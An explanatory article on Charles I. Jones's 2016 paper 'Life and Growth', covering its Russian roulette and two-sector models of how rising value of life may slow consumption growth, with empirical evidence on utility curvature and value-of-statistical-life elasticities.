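# "Life and Growth": Charles I. Jones's model of economic growth and deaths from new technology

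## The value of life and the decision to stop research

"Life and Growth" is a paper on the theory of economic growth by Charles I. Jones, an economist at Stanford University, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in April 2016. Most growth models track only how much the average person consumes. Jones also tracks whether that person survives, because new technologies affect both. Vaccines, surgical techniques and safer highways save lives, but pollution, nuclear accidents and global warming cause deaths. Jones examines how growth theory changes when it includes both effects.

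Jones's answer depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Under assumptions that economists commonly make, the value of a year of life rises faster than consumption, so a society that keeps getting richer should give up more and more consumption growth for safety. The consumption growth rate that best fits people's own preferences can then be well below the rate the economy could reach, and in some cases it is zero, though Jones was not forecasting that growth will stop.

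During the twentieth century, life expectancy in the United States rose from under 50 years to 77, and average incomes rose about sevenfold. The economist William Nordhaus used to ask friends and colleagues whether they would rather have the health care of 2000 with the income of 1900, or the reverse, a question that partly motivated the paper. Nordhaus concluded that the two gains were about equally valuable (Jones 2013, a short research summary also titled *Life and Growth*). If he was right, a theory that counts only consumption leaves out about half of the century's gains.

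### From "The Costs of Economic Growth" to "Life and Growth"

The project began in 2008 with a darker title and a different model. Jones, in *The Costs of Economic Growth*, attached a danger level to every new product. Researchers learned the danger as soon as they made the discovery and then decided whether to finish the work, and the firms responsible paid a fee for each person they killed. The central choice was a safety cutoff, which Jones compared to choosing how fast to drive. He concluded that the rising value of life would slow the optimal rate of growth significantly. By September 2009 he had gone further: the abstract that Hargaden (2009), in *The Costs of Economic Growth*, reproduced on an economics blog allows for optimal growth "falling all the way to zero". Economists discussed the paper that October at the NBER's *Economic Fluctuations and Growth* meeting in New York. (The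 NBER, the National Bureau of Economic Research, is the main American network for working papers in economics.)

The 2009 draft contained the first "Russian roulette" model of growth, according to Jones's revision history in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*. A November 2010 draft was already titled *Life and Growth* and already had some researchers working on consumption and others on saving lives (Jones 2010), although the revision history dates the new title to May 2011, along with a new main model and new evidence. The third version, from April 2013, turned the Russian roulette example into a formal model, made population growth constant, and added evidence from patents. The paper was published three years later.

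### Health as a luxury good

The mechanism came from an earlier paper on a narrower question, why US health spending had risen. The United States devoted 5.2 percent of its resources to health care in 1950 and 15.4 percent in 2000. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), Hall and Jones argued that much of this rise could be a sensible response to getting richer. In their account, health is a luxury good, meaning that people whose income rises by 10 percent want to raise their health spending by well over 10 percent.

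In Hall and Jones's simplest model, a person divides a fixed income between consumption and health. Health spending lengthens life, and lifetime well-being is the number of years lived multiplied by the well-being of each year. The best ratio of health spending to consumption equals the percentage increase in lifespan from 1 percent more health spending, divided by the percentage increase in each year's well-being from 1 percent more consumption. As people grow richer, the second percentage shrinks, so the share of income going to health rises unless the first shrinks at least as fast. Hall and Jones called this a race and said explicitly that the health share might not keep rising. For example, it would eventually stop rising if nobody could live past 100 whatever the spending.

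"Life and Growth" extends the same idea from spending to research. If richer people want to spend more of their income on staying alive, perhaps they should also want different research, or less of it.

### Why the zero point matters

Both papers rest on flow utility, u(c), the well-being a person gets from living one period at consumption c. Jones uses a standard formula with one addition:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

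The parameter γ, the curvature of utility, measures how quickly the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as consumption rises. An extra unit adds c^(−γ) to utility. Doubling a person's consumption therefore cuts the value of an extra unit to a quarter if γ = 2, to half if γ = 1, and to about 71 percent if γ = 1/2. The utility formula is undefined at γ = 1, so economists use its limiting form, log utility, u(c) = ū + log c.

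Jones adds a constant, ū, to the usual utility function. In most economic models such a constant has no effect on choices, because it cancels when people compare one level of consumption with another. It matters for choices about survival, which compare life at some level of consumption with death. Jones sets the utility of death at zero, though any other number would do, since only the gap between life and death affects behavior. A life worth living must then have positive utility, but when γ is above 1 the consumption term is always negative (at γ = 2 it is −1/c). Without ū, the people in the model would therefore prefer death however rich they became.

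Adding a positive ū fixes this. As consumption grows, −1/c rises toward zero, so total utility rises toward ū but never reaches it. For any γ above 1, ū is therefore also the upper limit on how good a period of life can be. Log utility and utility with γ below 1 have no upper limit.

Hall and Jones noted that many earlier studies of longevity omitted the constant and therefore had to keep γ between 0 and 1. This restriction excluded the case that produces a rising health share.

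### The price of a year of life

Economists can't observe utility directly, but they can observe how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million and on average prevent one death, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. This figure summarizes many small trades between money and risk, and is not the price of any particular person's life. As Trammell and Jones (2026) write in *When GDP Misleads*, willingness to pay for small risk reductions "reveals the value of remaining lifetime utility".

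The link to the formula is short. Say a person faces a small probability ε of losing a year of life, worth u(c). Giving up x units of consumption costs u′(c)x in utility, where u′(c) is the worth of one extra unit. The most the person will pay to remove the risk satisfies u′(c)x = εu(c), so the price per unit of risk is u(c)/u′(c). That is the value of a year of life, measured in consumption. Dividing once more by c gives the relative value of life, v(c), the value of one year of life as a multiple of one year's consumption:

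v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c) = ūc^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

The second step uses u′(c)c = c^(1−γ). In the log case u′(c)c equals 1, so v(c) is simply ū + log c.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a later paper on extinction risk, Jones (2023) takes the value of a statistical life to be about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with perhaps 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If every unit of consumption were worth the same, v would be 1. It exceeds 1 because the first units, which buy food and shelter, are worth far more than the marginal units that people give up for safety.

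As consumption grows, v rises if γ is above 1, because the term ūc^(γ−1) increases. With log utility, v also rises, but only as fast as log c. If γ is below 1, v stays at 1/(1−γ) when ū = 0 and falls toward that value when ū is positive. With γ = 2, matching v = 6 at today's consumption requires ū = 7, so v(c) = 7c − 1. Doubling consumption then raises v from 6 to 13, and the absolute value of a year of life, v times c, from 6 to 26.

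The intuition is that consuming more on any given day brings diminishing returns. *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2011) gives the example of sushi for breakfast, which adds little for someone who is already having it for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack. An additional day of eating well does not lose value in this way, and it is worth more the better one eats.

Extra years might also add less to well-being as life gets longer. Hall and Jones let lifetime well-being rise less than in proportion to the length of life, even much less, and health's share of spending still grew with income. Their result required that a 1 percent longer life keep adding a steady percentage to well-being while a 1 percent rise in consumption added less and less.

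The formula is less convincing at low incomes. When γ is above 1, there is always some low level of consumption at which utility is zero and below which death would be preferable. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, the third version of the paper, calls this level very low for plausible parameter values and sets it aside. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, though, it is a seventh of today's average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries. Taken literally, the formula implies that a typical life there is worse than no life, which is hard to believe. This matters little for an argument about rich countries getting richer, but it is a good reason not to apply the same numbers to the whole world.

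### Russian roulette

The simple model in the 2013 version applies v(c) to a single decision, whether to do research. Each period a new person arrives, inherits a stock of knowledge that provides consumption c, and lives for at most that one period. Research raises consumption by a fraction ḡ with probability 1−π and causes a disaster that kills the person with probability π. Without research, consumption stays at c and there is no danger.

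Death has utility zero, so research has expected utility (1−π)u(c(1+ḡ)), and stopping has utility u(c). The person does research when the first is larger. That comparison is exact, but an approximation shows more clearly what drives it. For small ḡ, utility after a success is about u(c) + u′(c)ḡc. Substituting this in and cancelling leaves

(1−π)u′(c)ḡc > πu(c)

On the left is the chance of success times the utility of the extra consumption. On the right is the chance of disaster times everything the person would lose. Dividing both sides by (1−π)u′(c)c gives the rule: research continues as long as

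ḡ > [π/(1−π)] × v(c)

Since ḡ and π are fixed, only v(c) can change the decision as society gets richer.

The assumption that people live for one period matters little here, even though a real disaster would cost them decades. In the basic model of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones gives a whole population an unending stream of consumption. Growth raises the whole stream, and a catastrophe ends it. The length of the future multiplies both the gain and the loss, so it cancels, again leaving a comparison of growth with risk times v(c).

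When γ is below 1 and ū = 0, v(c) is constant, so if research is worth the risk once, it is always worth it, and the economy grows exponentially apart from occasional disasters. Research is worth the risk exactly when (1−π)(1+ḡ)^(1−γ) > 1, which does not depend on consumption.

When γ is above 1, v(c) grows without limit, so it must eventually violate the rule for continuing research. The ceiling on utility, ū, leads to the same conclusion. The expected utility of research can never exceed (1−π)ū, however large the gain in consumption, while the utility of stopping rises toward ū as consumption grows. Stopping therefore eventually yields more utility than research could.

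Research also ends under log utility, even though log utility has no such ceiling. Research is worthwhile exactly when (1−π)log(1+ḡ) > π(ū + log c). The left side is fixed, while the right side grows slowly but without limit as c rises, so the inequality eventually fails.

### An illustration

How soon research ends differs enormously between the cases. In this illustration, consumption today is 1, v is 6, a successful round of research raises consumption by 2 percent, and each round has a 0.1 percent chance of disaster. The value of v is Jones's figure for the United States, and the risk is made up.

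With γ = 2 and ū = 7, the exact rule stops research once consumption reaches about 2.9 times today's level. That takes 55 successful rounds. With log utility and ū = 6, research stops only at about 970,000 times today's level, after some 700 rounds. With γ = 1/2 and ū = 0, v stays at 2 and research never stops. (That last case does not match v = 6 today. Raising ū to 4 would make it match, but v would then fall back toward 2 as consumption grew, so research would still go on forever.)

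The approximate rule can also run in reverse, to give the largest chance of disaster per round that people should accept for 2 percent growth:

| Consumption (today = 1) | γ = 1/2, ū = 0 | Log utility, ū = 6 | γ = 2, ū = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v = 2; risk up to 0.99% | v = 6; risk up to 0.33% | v = 6; risk up to 0.33% |
| 3 | v = 2; 0.99% | v = 7.1; 0.28% | v = 20; 0.10% |
| 10 | v = 2; 0.99% | v = 8.3; 0.24% | v = 69; 0.03% |
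| 100 | v = 2; 0.99% | v = 10.6; 0.19% | v = 699; 0.003% |

The first row is the same for log utility and γ = 2. Once v is matched to how people value risk today, the curvature of utility barely affects whether to do the next round of research, but it determines how fast tolerance for risk shrinks afterward. If the true risk were 0.5 percent a round, it would be best to stop immediately in both cases.

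Log utility is also a somewhat misleading stand-in for "γ a bit above 1". If v = 6 today, growth stops at nearly a million times today's consumption under log utility, but at about 500 times when γ = 1.1, about 7 times when γ = 1.5, and 1.75 times when γ = 3. The theoretical result that growth ends whenever γ is 1 or more therefore includes both limits that people now alive might reach and limits so remote that they hardly matter. Which applies depends on γ, and economists disagree about its value.

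When γ = 2, utility cannot exceed 7. Once consumption is 143 times today's level, utility is already 6.993, so even a round of research that would make consumption infinite would not justify a 0.1 percent chance of death.

### What the model leaves out

Each person in Jones's model is selfish and, when deciding whether to take the risk, ignores the benefit to later generations, who inherit the ideas that each generation discovers. Counting that benefit would make research stop later. For γ of 1 or more, research would still stop as long as the benefit to later generations gets a finite weight, because v(c) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of ḡ.

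The model also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of one person in a thousand, because someone who cares only about their own survival faces the same risk in both cases. But human extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, a loss that only later models account for.

A larger simplification is that society must choose between the full growth rate ḡ, with its fixed risk, and no growth at all. In the 2011 version, each generation picks its own growth rate g, and its chance of surviving into a second period of life is e^(−δg), so faster growth means more deaths. Jones gives an example with γ = 1/2 and δ = 1/10 in which consumption grows fivefold every generation, forever. The formula implies that about a third of each generation in this example dies before its second period. When γ is 1 or more, growth instead slows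 smoothly to zero and consumption settles at a constant level.

That constant level of consumption depends on how the death rate varies with growth. If the death rate rises more than in proportion to growth, so that the first bit of growth carries almost no risk, growth still slows toward zero but consumption rises without bound. Jones considered the slowdown the more robust prediction. The abrupt halt in the Russian roulette model is due in large part to its fixed, unavoidable risk.

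This model also leaves out research that saves lives. Research can only make people richer or kill them, and a society that stops it faces no danger. Real societies face many dangers whether or not anyone does research, and some research has made life safer by producing medical innovations, anti-lock brakes and airplane autopilots. A rich society that values survival highly has a reason to want more such research, which is why Jones's main model divides scientists between consumption and life-saving.

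## How research shifts from consumption to saving lives

In Jones's main model, society chooses how many scientists look for ideas that raise consumption and how many look for ideas that save lives, not whether to do research at all. New ideas do not cause deaths in this model. People die at a background rate that life-saving goods reduce, but the scientists and workers who provide those goods cannot also work on raising consumption.

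### Two kinds of ideas

Jones's life-saving goods include drugs and surgery, as well as pollution scrubbers in coal plants, airbags, child safety locks, lifeguards at swimming pools and warning labels on cigarettes. Consumption means everything else, so spending more on health care does not count as consuming more. The two kinds of ideas can also be features of one product. For example, Jones suggested in the 2011 version that engineers can make a new car engine more powerful or make it pollute less.

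Let A be the stock of consumption ideas and B the stock of life-saving ideas. Total output of consumption goods, C, and of life-saving goods, H, depends on ideas and on the number of workers in each sector, L_c and L_h:

C = A^α L_c and H = B^α L_h

The parameter α measures how much ideas add to output per worker. If α = 1, doubling the stock of ideas doubles what each worker produces. Scientists add to the two stocks each year by

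new consumption ideas = S_a^λ A^φ and new life-saving ideas = S_b^λ B^φ

where S_a and S_b are the numbers of scientists in each field. The parameter λ measures how much extra scientists speed up discovery. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The parameter φ measures how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. Jones assumes that φ is below 1, so steady growth requires ever more scientists.

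Jones deliberately gives both sectors the same α, λ and φ, so that neither kind of idea is easier to find; he had no real evidence that one is. Any shift between the sectors must then come from people's preferences and from how well life-saving goods work.

The death rate, m, depends on life-saving goods per person, h:

m = h^(−β)

The mortality elasticity, β, is the percentage fall in the death rate when h rises by 1 percent. With β = 0.25, doubling h cuts the death rate by 16 percent, and halving the death rate takes sixteen times as much h.

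At every date, society chooses three fractions: the fraction s of scientists who work on consumption ideas, the fraction ℓ of workers who make consumption goods, and the fraction of the population who are scientists. The last becomes constant in the long run, so the interesting results concern s and ℓ.

### Growth with fixed shares

Jones first works out what happens if all three fractions stay fixed. Population grows at a constant rate n̄, so the number of scientists in each field grows at n̄ too.

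The growth rate of A is new ideas divided by existing ones, or S_a^λ/A^(1−φ). It can be constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow at the same rate, which requires λn̄ = (1−φ)g_A, where g_A is the growth rate of A. Consumption per person is A^α times a constant, so it grows α times as fast as A. This gives the feasible growth rate:

ḡ = αλn̄/(1−φ)

If k denotes αλ/(1−φ), then ḡ = kn̄. Life-saving goods per person also grow at ḡ, and the death rate falls toward zero at the rate βḡ.

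All long-run growth in the model depends on population growth. If the population stopped growing, ḡ would be zero and there would be no steady growth for safety concerns to slow. Jones later studied a shrinking population in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) and found that living standards stagnate in standard models. "Life and Growth" assumes that n̄ is positive and examines whether fixed shares are the best choice.

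### How many workers should save lives?

The planner in the model chooses the shares of labor in each activity to maximize the expected lifetime utility of a representative person. To divide workers between sectors, the planner compares what one sector gains with what the other loses when a few workers move.

Suppose the planner moves a small fraction ε of all workers from consumption to life-saving. Consumption falls by the fraction ε/ℓ, which costs u′(c)c × ε/ℓ in utility. Life-saving goods rise by the fraction ε/(1−ℓ), which lowers the death rate by βm × ε/(1−ℓ). Each death avoided is worth the utility of a remaining lifetime, W. At the best division the cost equals the gain, so

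(1−ℓ)/ℓ = β × m × V, where V = W/(u′(c)c)

V, the relative value of a remaining lifetime, is the value of a statistical life divided by one year's consumption. With the earlier figures of $10 million and $40,000, V is 250. If the death rate is 1 percent a year and β = 0.25, the right side is 0.625, and about 38 percent of workers should make life-saving goods. This is a rough illustration, and the share is probably too high because the model gives everyone the same death rate. Most real deaths occur among old people, who have fewer years left to lose than the 40-year-old on whom the $10 million figure is based.

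V equals v(c), the relative value of a single year of life, divided by ρ + m − g_W, where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, m is the death rate, and g_W is the growth rate of W. When γ is above 1, utility approaches its ceiling, so W stops growing. The death rate also approaches zero, so V ends up close to v(c)/ρ. In the long run, V therefore grows at the same rate as v(c), which is (γ−1) times the growth rate of consumption.

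The division of scientists between the sectors follows the same product, m × V, multiplied by a term that eventually becomes constant. In the long run, workers and scientists therefore move between the sectors at the same rate.

Jones describes the result as a race between the falling death rate and the rising value of life. As society gets richer, fewer deaths remain to be prevented, which is a reason to spend less on preventing them, but each life also becomes more valuable, which is a reason to spend more. If both sectors grew at ḡ, the death rate would fall at βḡ and the relative value of life would rise at (γ−1)ḡ. The reason to spend more is therefore stronger if γ−1 is greater than β, or γ > 1 + β.

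### When the value of life wins

If γ is above 1 + β, m × V grows without limit, and the fractions of workers and scientists in the consumption sector both shrink toward zero at the same long-run rate, z. Two equations determine z and consumption growth, g_c.

The first comes from production. A shrinking share of workers lowers consumption growth by z. A shrinking share of scientists slows the growth of A, which lowers consumption growth by another kz. So

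g_c = ḡ − (1+k)z

The second comes from the planner's rule. Almost everyone ends up in the life-saving sector, so life-saving goods per person grow at the full rate ḡ and the death rate falls at βḡ. As ℓ shrinks at rate z, the ratio (1−ℓ)/ℓ grows at rate z, and it must keep pace with m × V:

z = (γ−1)g_c − βḡ

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

z = ḡ(γ−1−β)/[1+(γ−1)(1+k)]

g_c = ḡ × [1+β(1+k)]/[1+(γ−1)(1+k)]

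The fraction multiplying ḡ in the last line is the drag factor. It is below 1 whenever γ is above 1 + β, so optimal consumption growth is slower than society could achieve.

If k = 1, β = 0.25, γ = 2 and the feasible growth rate ḡ is 3 percent, the drag factor is 1.5/3, or one half, so consumption grows 1.5 percent a year. The consumption sector's shares of workers and scientists shrink 0.75 percent a year, halving about every 92 years. With k = 1, a feasible rate of 3 percent requires the population to grow 3 percent a year, much faster than the world's population is growing now. At 1 percent population growth, the feasible rate would be 1 percent and the optimal rate 0.5 percent, because the drag factor does not depend on population growth and would still be one half.

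Over a century, consumption growing at 1.5 percent a year rises about 4.5-fold, compared with 20-fold at 3 percent. In return, people get a lower death rate, though in the long run it falls at 0.75 percent a year, the same as under fixed shares. In this example, a society that gradually moves nearly all its scientists and workers into life-saving ends up with about four times as many life-saving goods per person as one that keeps half of each there forever, and a death rate about 29 percent lower.

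This return may seem small, but it justifies giving up so much consumption because the gain from more consumption shrinks faster than the gain from more life-saving goods. With γ = 2, the value of a 1 percent increase in consumption is proportional to 1/c, which shrinks 1.5 percent a year on the optimal path. The number of deaths prevented by a 1 percent increase in life-saving goods shrinks only half as fast.

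The same reasoning explains why, oddly, the drag factor slows consumption growth more when life-saving goods are less effective. Lowering β from 0.25 to 0.1 in the example reduces consumption growth from 1.5 to 1.2 percent a year. A low β means that deaths are hard to prevent, so many remain even in a very rich society, which still has reason to keep moving resources into preventing them. The slower growth is a long-run result, because at any given date a lower β also directly reduces the gain from adding workers to the life-saving sector.

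Jones points out that ordinary policies can change the long-run growth rate in his model if they change how fast scientists leave the consumption sector. In most models where long-run growth depends on population growth, such policies have no effect on the long-run rate.

### When the death rate falls faster

If γ is below 1 + β, workers and scientists move the other way. Consumption grows at the full rate ḡ, and the life-saving sector's shares shrink toward zero. For γ between 1 and 1 + β, growth in life-saving goods per person is the mirror image of the earlier result:

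g_h = ḡ × [1+(γ−1)(1+k)]/[1+β(1+k)]

When γ is 1 or less, the relative value of life has no lasting growth rate to offset the falling death rate, and the fraction's numerator is 1. If γ equals 1 + β, both sectors grow at ḡ and the shares settle at constant levels between zero and one. Jones calls this case a knife edge because nothing requires people's preferences and the effectiveness of life-saving goods to be related in this exact way.

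The following table keeps k = 1, β = 0.25 and ḡ = 3 percent and changes only γ. All figures are long-run annual rates.

| γ | Consumption growth | Growth of life-saving goods | Fall in death rate | Which sector's shares shrink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0.50% | Life-saving, by 0.50% |
| 1.1 | 3.0% | 2.4% | 0.60% | Life-saving, by 0.30% |
| 1.25 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.75% | Neither |
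| 2 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.75% | Consumption, by 0.75% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.0% | 0.75% | Consumption, by 1.05% |

In the row for γ = 1.1, the value of life, v(c), rises without limit as people get richer, but research still shifts toward consumption because the death rate falls faster than v(c) rises. In this model, a rising v(c) therefore slows consumption growth only if it rises faster than the death rate falls.

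With log utility, society eventually stops all research in the simple Russian roulette model, but in the main two-sector model it devotes a growing share of its scientists to consumption. In his 2013 introduction, Jones counts log utility among the preferences that lead society to value safety over consumption growth. That is true in the Russian roulette model but not in the long run of the two-sector model.

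The death rate falls in every row of the table, even when research shifts toward consumption. With log utility, the share of scientists working on life-saving ideas shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, but the population grows by 3 percent, so the number of these scientists still rises.

### GDP still grows at the full rate

Long-run GDP growth is the same in all cases, even when consumption growth slows, and only its composition differs. GDP includes life-saving goods, so its growth per person is an average of growth in the two sectors, weighted by their shares of spending. Consumption's share equals ℓ, the fraction of workers who make consumption goods. When γ is above 1 + β, this share approaches zero, so GDP growth approaches ḡ, the growth rate of life-saving goods. When γ is below 1 + β, spending shifts toward consumption, which then grows at ḡ.

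In the example with γ = 2, GDP eventually grows at nearly 3 percent while ordinary consumption grows half as fast, a difference that GDP figures alone would not show. Jones's result is thus about what a rich society should produce more of, and it is not an argument for a stagnant economy.

The model also gives a reason to be careful with GDP as a measure of living standards. Trammell and Jones list several conditions under which GDP can mislead. One, which holds in "Life and Growth", is that people want to divide their spending differently as they get richer.

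### Why consumption growth slows but never stops

Optimal consumption growth can fall to zero in the Russian roulette model. In the two-sector model, it can become very slow but always stays positive, because the drag factor's numerator is always above 1 and its denominator is finite. Even with γ = 10 in the example, consumption would grow about 0.24 percent a year. The consumption sector's share of scientists always shrinks more slowly than the population grows, so the number of scientists looking for consumption ideas keeps rising. When γ = 2, that number rises 2.25 percent a year.

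In the Russian roulette model, the death rate depends on how fast the economy grows, and the only way to be safe is to stop growing. In the two-sector model, the death rate depends on the level of life-saving technology and on how many people put that technology to use. A society can grow while its death rate falls, and it gives up some consumption growth only because it has better uses for its scientists. Clancy (2023) writes in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that growth in the fuller model is not bad in itself, but it competes with safety for the resources that go into innovation.

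Jones thought growth would probably still end when γ is high, even if the Russian roulette model also included life-saving research. Deaths would remain tied to growth as long as each new idea raised consumption by a fixed percentage and carried a small risk of disaster. He regarded the two models as complements and acknowledged that economists have little information about which assumptions are right.

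The paper opens with the dangers of new technology, but in its main model new technology creates none of those dangers. The model describes well how a society decides how much research to devote to cancer or road safety, but it is less suited to deciding whether to develop a technology that could itself kill many people.

The direction of the shift over time also depends on assumptions that have little to do with γ. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies an artificial intelligence company that divides its computing power among serving customers, making its systems more capable and making them safer. Gan finds that when the computing power for extra safety research comes from customers, the ratio of safety's share to customers' share should usually be highest at the start and fall later, the opposite of Jones's pattern. Three assumptions explain the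 reversal. Services lost by customers count the same at every date, so getting richer has no effect. The danger ends after a limited period, so early safety knowledge protects against more of it. Progress in safety depends on the share of computing power devoted to it, not the absolute amount.

### Whose lives count

The planner in the 2013 version cares only about a representative person's lifetime, not about future generations. Jones chose this to show that the results do not depend on altruism, and he wrote that they would still hold if the planner also valued future generations.

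In the 2011 version, Jones has the planner add up the well-being of everyone alive at each date, with deaths reducing population growth. He also includes a part of mortality that no technology can reduce, so people do not come close to living forever. The long-run growth rates and the drag factor stay the same, so the slowdown in consumption growth does not require a selfish planner or a death rate that can fall to zero.

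Both versions describe what society should do, which may not be what markets would do. Jones acknowledged that one person's safety decisions can affect others, especially when humanity's survival is at stake, but he set the problem aside. He noted that simple market versions of the model, with imperfect competition, would shift workers and scientists toward saving lives under the same conditions.

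## Evidence for the shift and estimates of its size

In Jones's main model, safety concerns slow consumption growth only if γ is above 1 + β. This condition can be compared with data using the value of a year of life, u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by 1 percent, u(c) rises by 1/v percent and u′(c) falls by γ percent, so the value of the year rises by about γ + 1/v percent. This percentage is the income elasticity of the value of life. If v = 6 and β = 0.25, Jones's condition holds only when the elasticity is above about 1.42. If the value of life rose in proportion to income, γ would be about 0.83, and in the long run research would shift toward consumption.

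### Estimates of β and γ

Jones estimates β from two American trends. Between 1960 and 2007, age-adjusted death rates fell by 1.2 percent a year while inflation-adjusted health spending rose by 4.1 percent a year. Dividing the first by the second gives a β of 0.29. This estimate is probably too high, because it attributes the whole fall in death rates to health spending. Hall and Jones looked at each age group separately, allowed for other causes, and found values from 0.10 to 0.25 for people between 20 and 80. On these estimates, γ has to be above roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for the shift to occur.

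Most estimates of γ come from behavior unrelated to death. People with a high γ pay a lot to avoid financial risk and are reluctant to cut consumption now to have more later, even when interest rates are high. Jones reports that studies of asset prices and labor supply usually put γ above 1 and often above 1.5. The evidence on saving is more mixed. Robert Hall's 1988 study and several later ones using household data are consistent with a γ above 1.3, but Vissing-Jorgensen and Attanasio (2003) and Gruber (2006) found responses to interest rates that suggest a γ below 1.

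Even precise estimates based on saving and financial risk-taking would not measure how good life is compared with death, as the economist Philip Trammell points out in *Utility Growth and the VSL*. They also would not show whether the utility function itself changes over the decades as new products appear. For Jones's purposes, it is better to look directly at how the value of life changes as people get richer.

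### Does the value of life outpace income?

The evidence was thin and conflicting when Jones wrote. Viscusi and Aldy (2003) pooled many studies and found that the value of life rises more slowly than income. Jones contrasted this with two studies that each followed a single country over time, and he read both as showing that the value of life rises about twice as fast as income.

*Changes in the Value of Life, 1940–1980* (Costa and Kahn, 2004) estimates the value of life in the United States at ten-year intervals. It puts the income elasticity of that value at 1.5 to 1.7, a little lower than Jones's summary of the paper. After subtracting 1/v, γ is about 1.3 to 1.5, which is only just high enough.

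The other was a 2000 draft about Taiwan titled *Survival is a Luxury Good*. It was published with a different answer as *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu 2022). The published paper used yearly data from 1982 to 1997 on more than 10,000 workers in 26 industries. Workers in more dangerous industries earned more, and this premium gives the value of a statistical life. That value rose about fivefold, while household earnings rose by 60 percent and GDP per person grew about two and a half times. A direct comparison of these trends gives an elasticity between 2 and 5.

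Workers choose their jobs, and those who mind danger less end up in the dangerous industries, so a change in the average premium may not show how much more any given person would pay for safety. Hammitt and his coauthors therefore used characteristics such as age and education to predict the risk each worker would choose. They then calculated the value of life implied by that choice and compared it with household income across all workers and years. The estimated elasticity fell to between 0.65 and 0.91 with this method.

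This correction removes half of Jones's evidence that the value of life rises faster than income. However, Jones's model is about the effect of everyone getting richer together, and the corrected estimate probably reflects differences between richer and poorer workers at least as much, because the standard deviation of household earnings in 1982 was two thirds of the average, while the average rose by only 60 percent over the next 15 years.

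Other recent estimates show the same divide. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, found low income elasticities for the United States and higher ones elsewhere. Masterman and Viscusi (2018) used surveys that ask people what they would pay for safety, and found an elasticity of about 1.0 in poorer countries and 0.55 in richer ones. By contrast, Hammitt and other colleagues ran similar surveys in the Chinese city of Chengdu in 2005 and 2016 and found that the value of life had risen far faster than income.

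The longest American series for the value of a statistical life comes from Trammell and Jones, who joined Costa and Kahn's estimates to the $13.7 million that the US Department of Transportation used in 2024. After inflation, the value rose by about 4.3 percent a year from 1940 to 1980 but by only 0.4 percent a year after that. Over the whole period it rose by 2.2 percent a year, barely faster than consumption.

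| Study | Comparison | Elasticity | Above 1.42? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Aldy | Pooled studies | 0.5–0.6 | No |
| Viscusi and Masterman | Pooled studies | 0.5–0.7 in the US, just above 1.0 elsewhere | No |
| Masterman and Viscusi | Surveys in many countries | 0.94–1.05, or 0.65–0.80 after controlling for other factors | No |
| Hammitt and colleagues, corrected | Taiwanese workers | 0.65–0.91 | No |
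| Hammitt and colleagues, uncorrected | Taiwan over time, 1982–1997 | 2–5 | Yes |
| Costa and Kahn | US over time, 1940–1980 | 1.5–1.7 | Yes |
| Chengdu surveys | One city over time, 2005–2016 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Trammell and Jones | US over time, 1940–2024 | About 1.1, if consumption grew 2 percent a year | No |

The last row depends on joining Costa and Kahn's estimates, which cover men aged 18 to 30, to the government's single figure for everybody. Trammell warned against reading much into this step, because the groups differ and different methods give very different values. The apparent stagnation since 1980 could be partly an artifact of the change in source.

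Comparisons over time can also overstate the effect of income. If the new industries in a developing economy are safer and also offer better careers, older and more dangerous industries may have to raise pay to keep their workers, and part of that extra pay is unrelated to danger. Taiwan's workforce also got older during the period. People may also have become more afraid of death for reasons unrelated to income, or more aware of dangers that were always there. Hammitt and colleagues note a bias in the opposite direction, since workers in a developing economy may not at first realize that they can trade pay for safety.

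A low elasticity such as 0.55 would put γ at about 0.4, but most studies of attitudes to risk put it at 1 or more, sometimes above 5. Either the surveys behind the low estimates understate how much the value of life rises with income, or a single γ can't describe both financial risk and the risk of death. The second explanation may be right because, as Hammitt and his coauthors mention, the link between the two can break down when people are able to change their working hours.

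A deeper objection, from Trammell, is that Jones's argument assumes utility depends on consumption in the same way forever. If new products keep appearing, extra money may stay useful even to very rich people, and the value of life need not keep growing faster than consumption. The value of life could even fall if new products raised the benefit of extra spending by more than they raised the benefit of being alive.

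Overall, the evidence for Jones's condition is weaker than it was in 2013. Most later estimates support the case in which research shifts toward consumption. The studies that still support his condition compare the same country or city at different dates, which is closer to what his model describes, but they are few and hard to interpret.

### Where research and spending have gone

Jones also looks at what researchers work on, which is evidence that doesn't rely on estimates of the parameters. If γ is high enough, research should shift toward saving lives, and since 1960 a growing share of it has gone to health.

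The US National Institutes of Health published figures for health's share of all research spending only from the 1970s to the early 1990s, so Jones built a longer series. He added government and nonprofit health research to company-funded research on drugs, medical equipment and health services, then divided by all US research spending. For the earlier years he had to assume that 57 percent of research on surgical, optical and photographic instruments was medical, as it was in 1997 and 1998. In his series, health's share rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007. The series agrees closely with the official figures for the years they both cover.

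A similar calculation for eight rich countries shows a rise from about 9 percent in 1991 to 16 percent in 2006. This estimate is rougher because company data were missing for France and the United Kingdom, and because Jones counted half of all research on medical, precision and optical instruments as health research, a weight he called arbitrary. The eight countries include the United States, so the estimate is not independent of the first.

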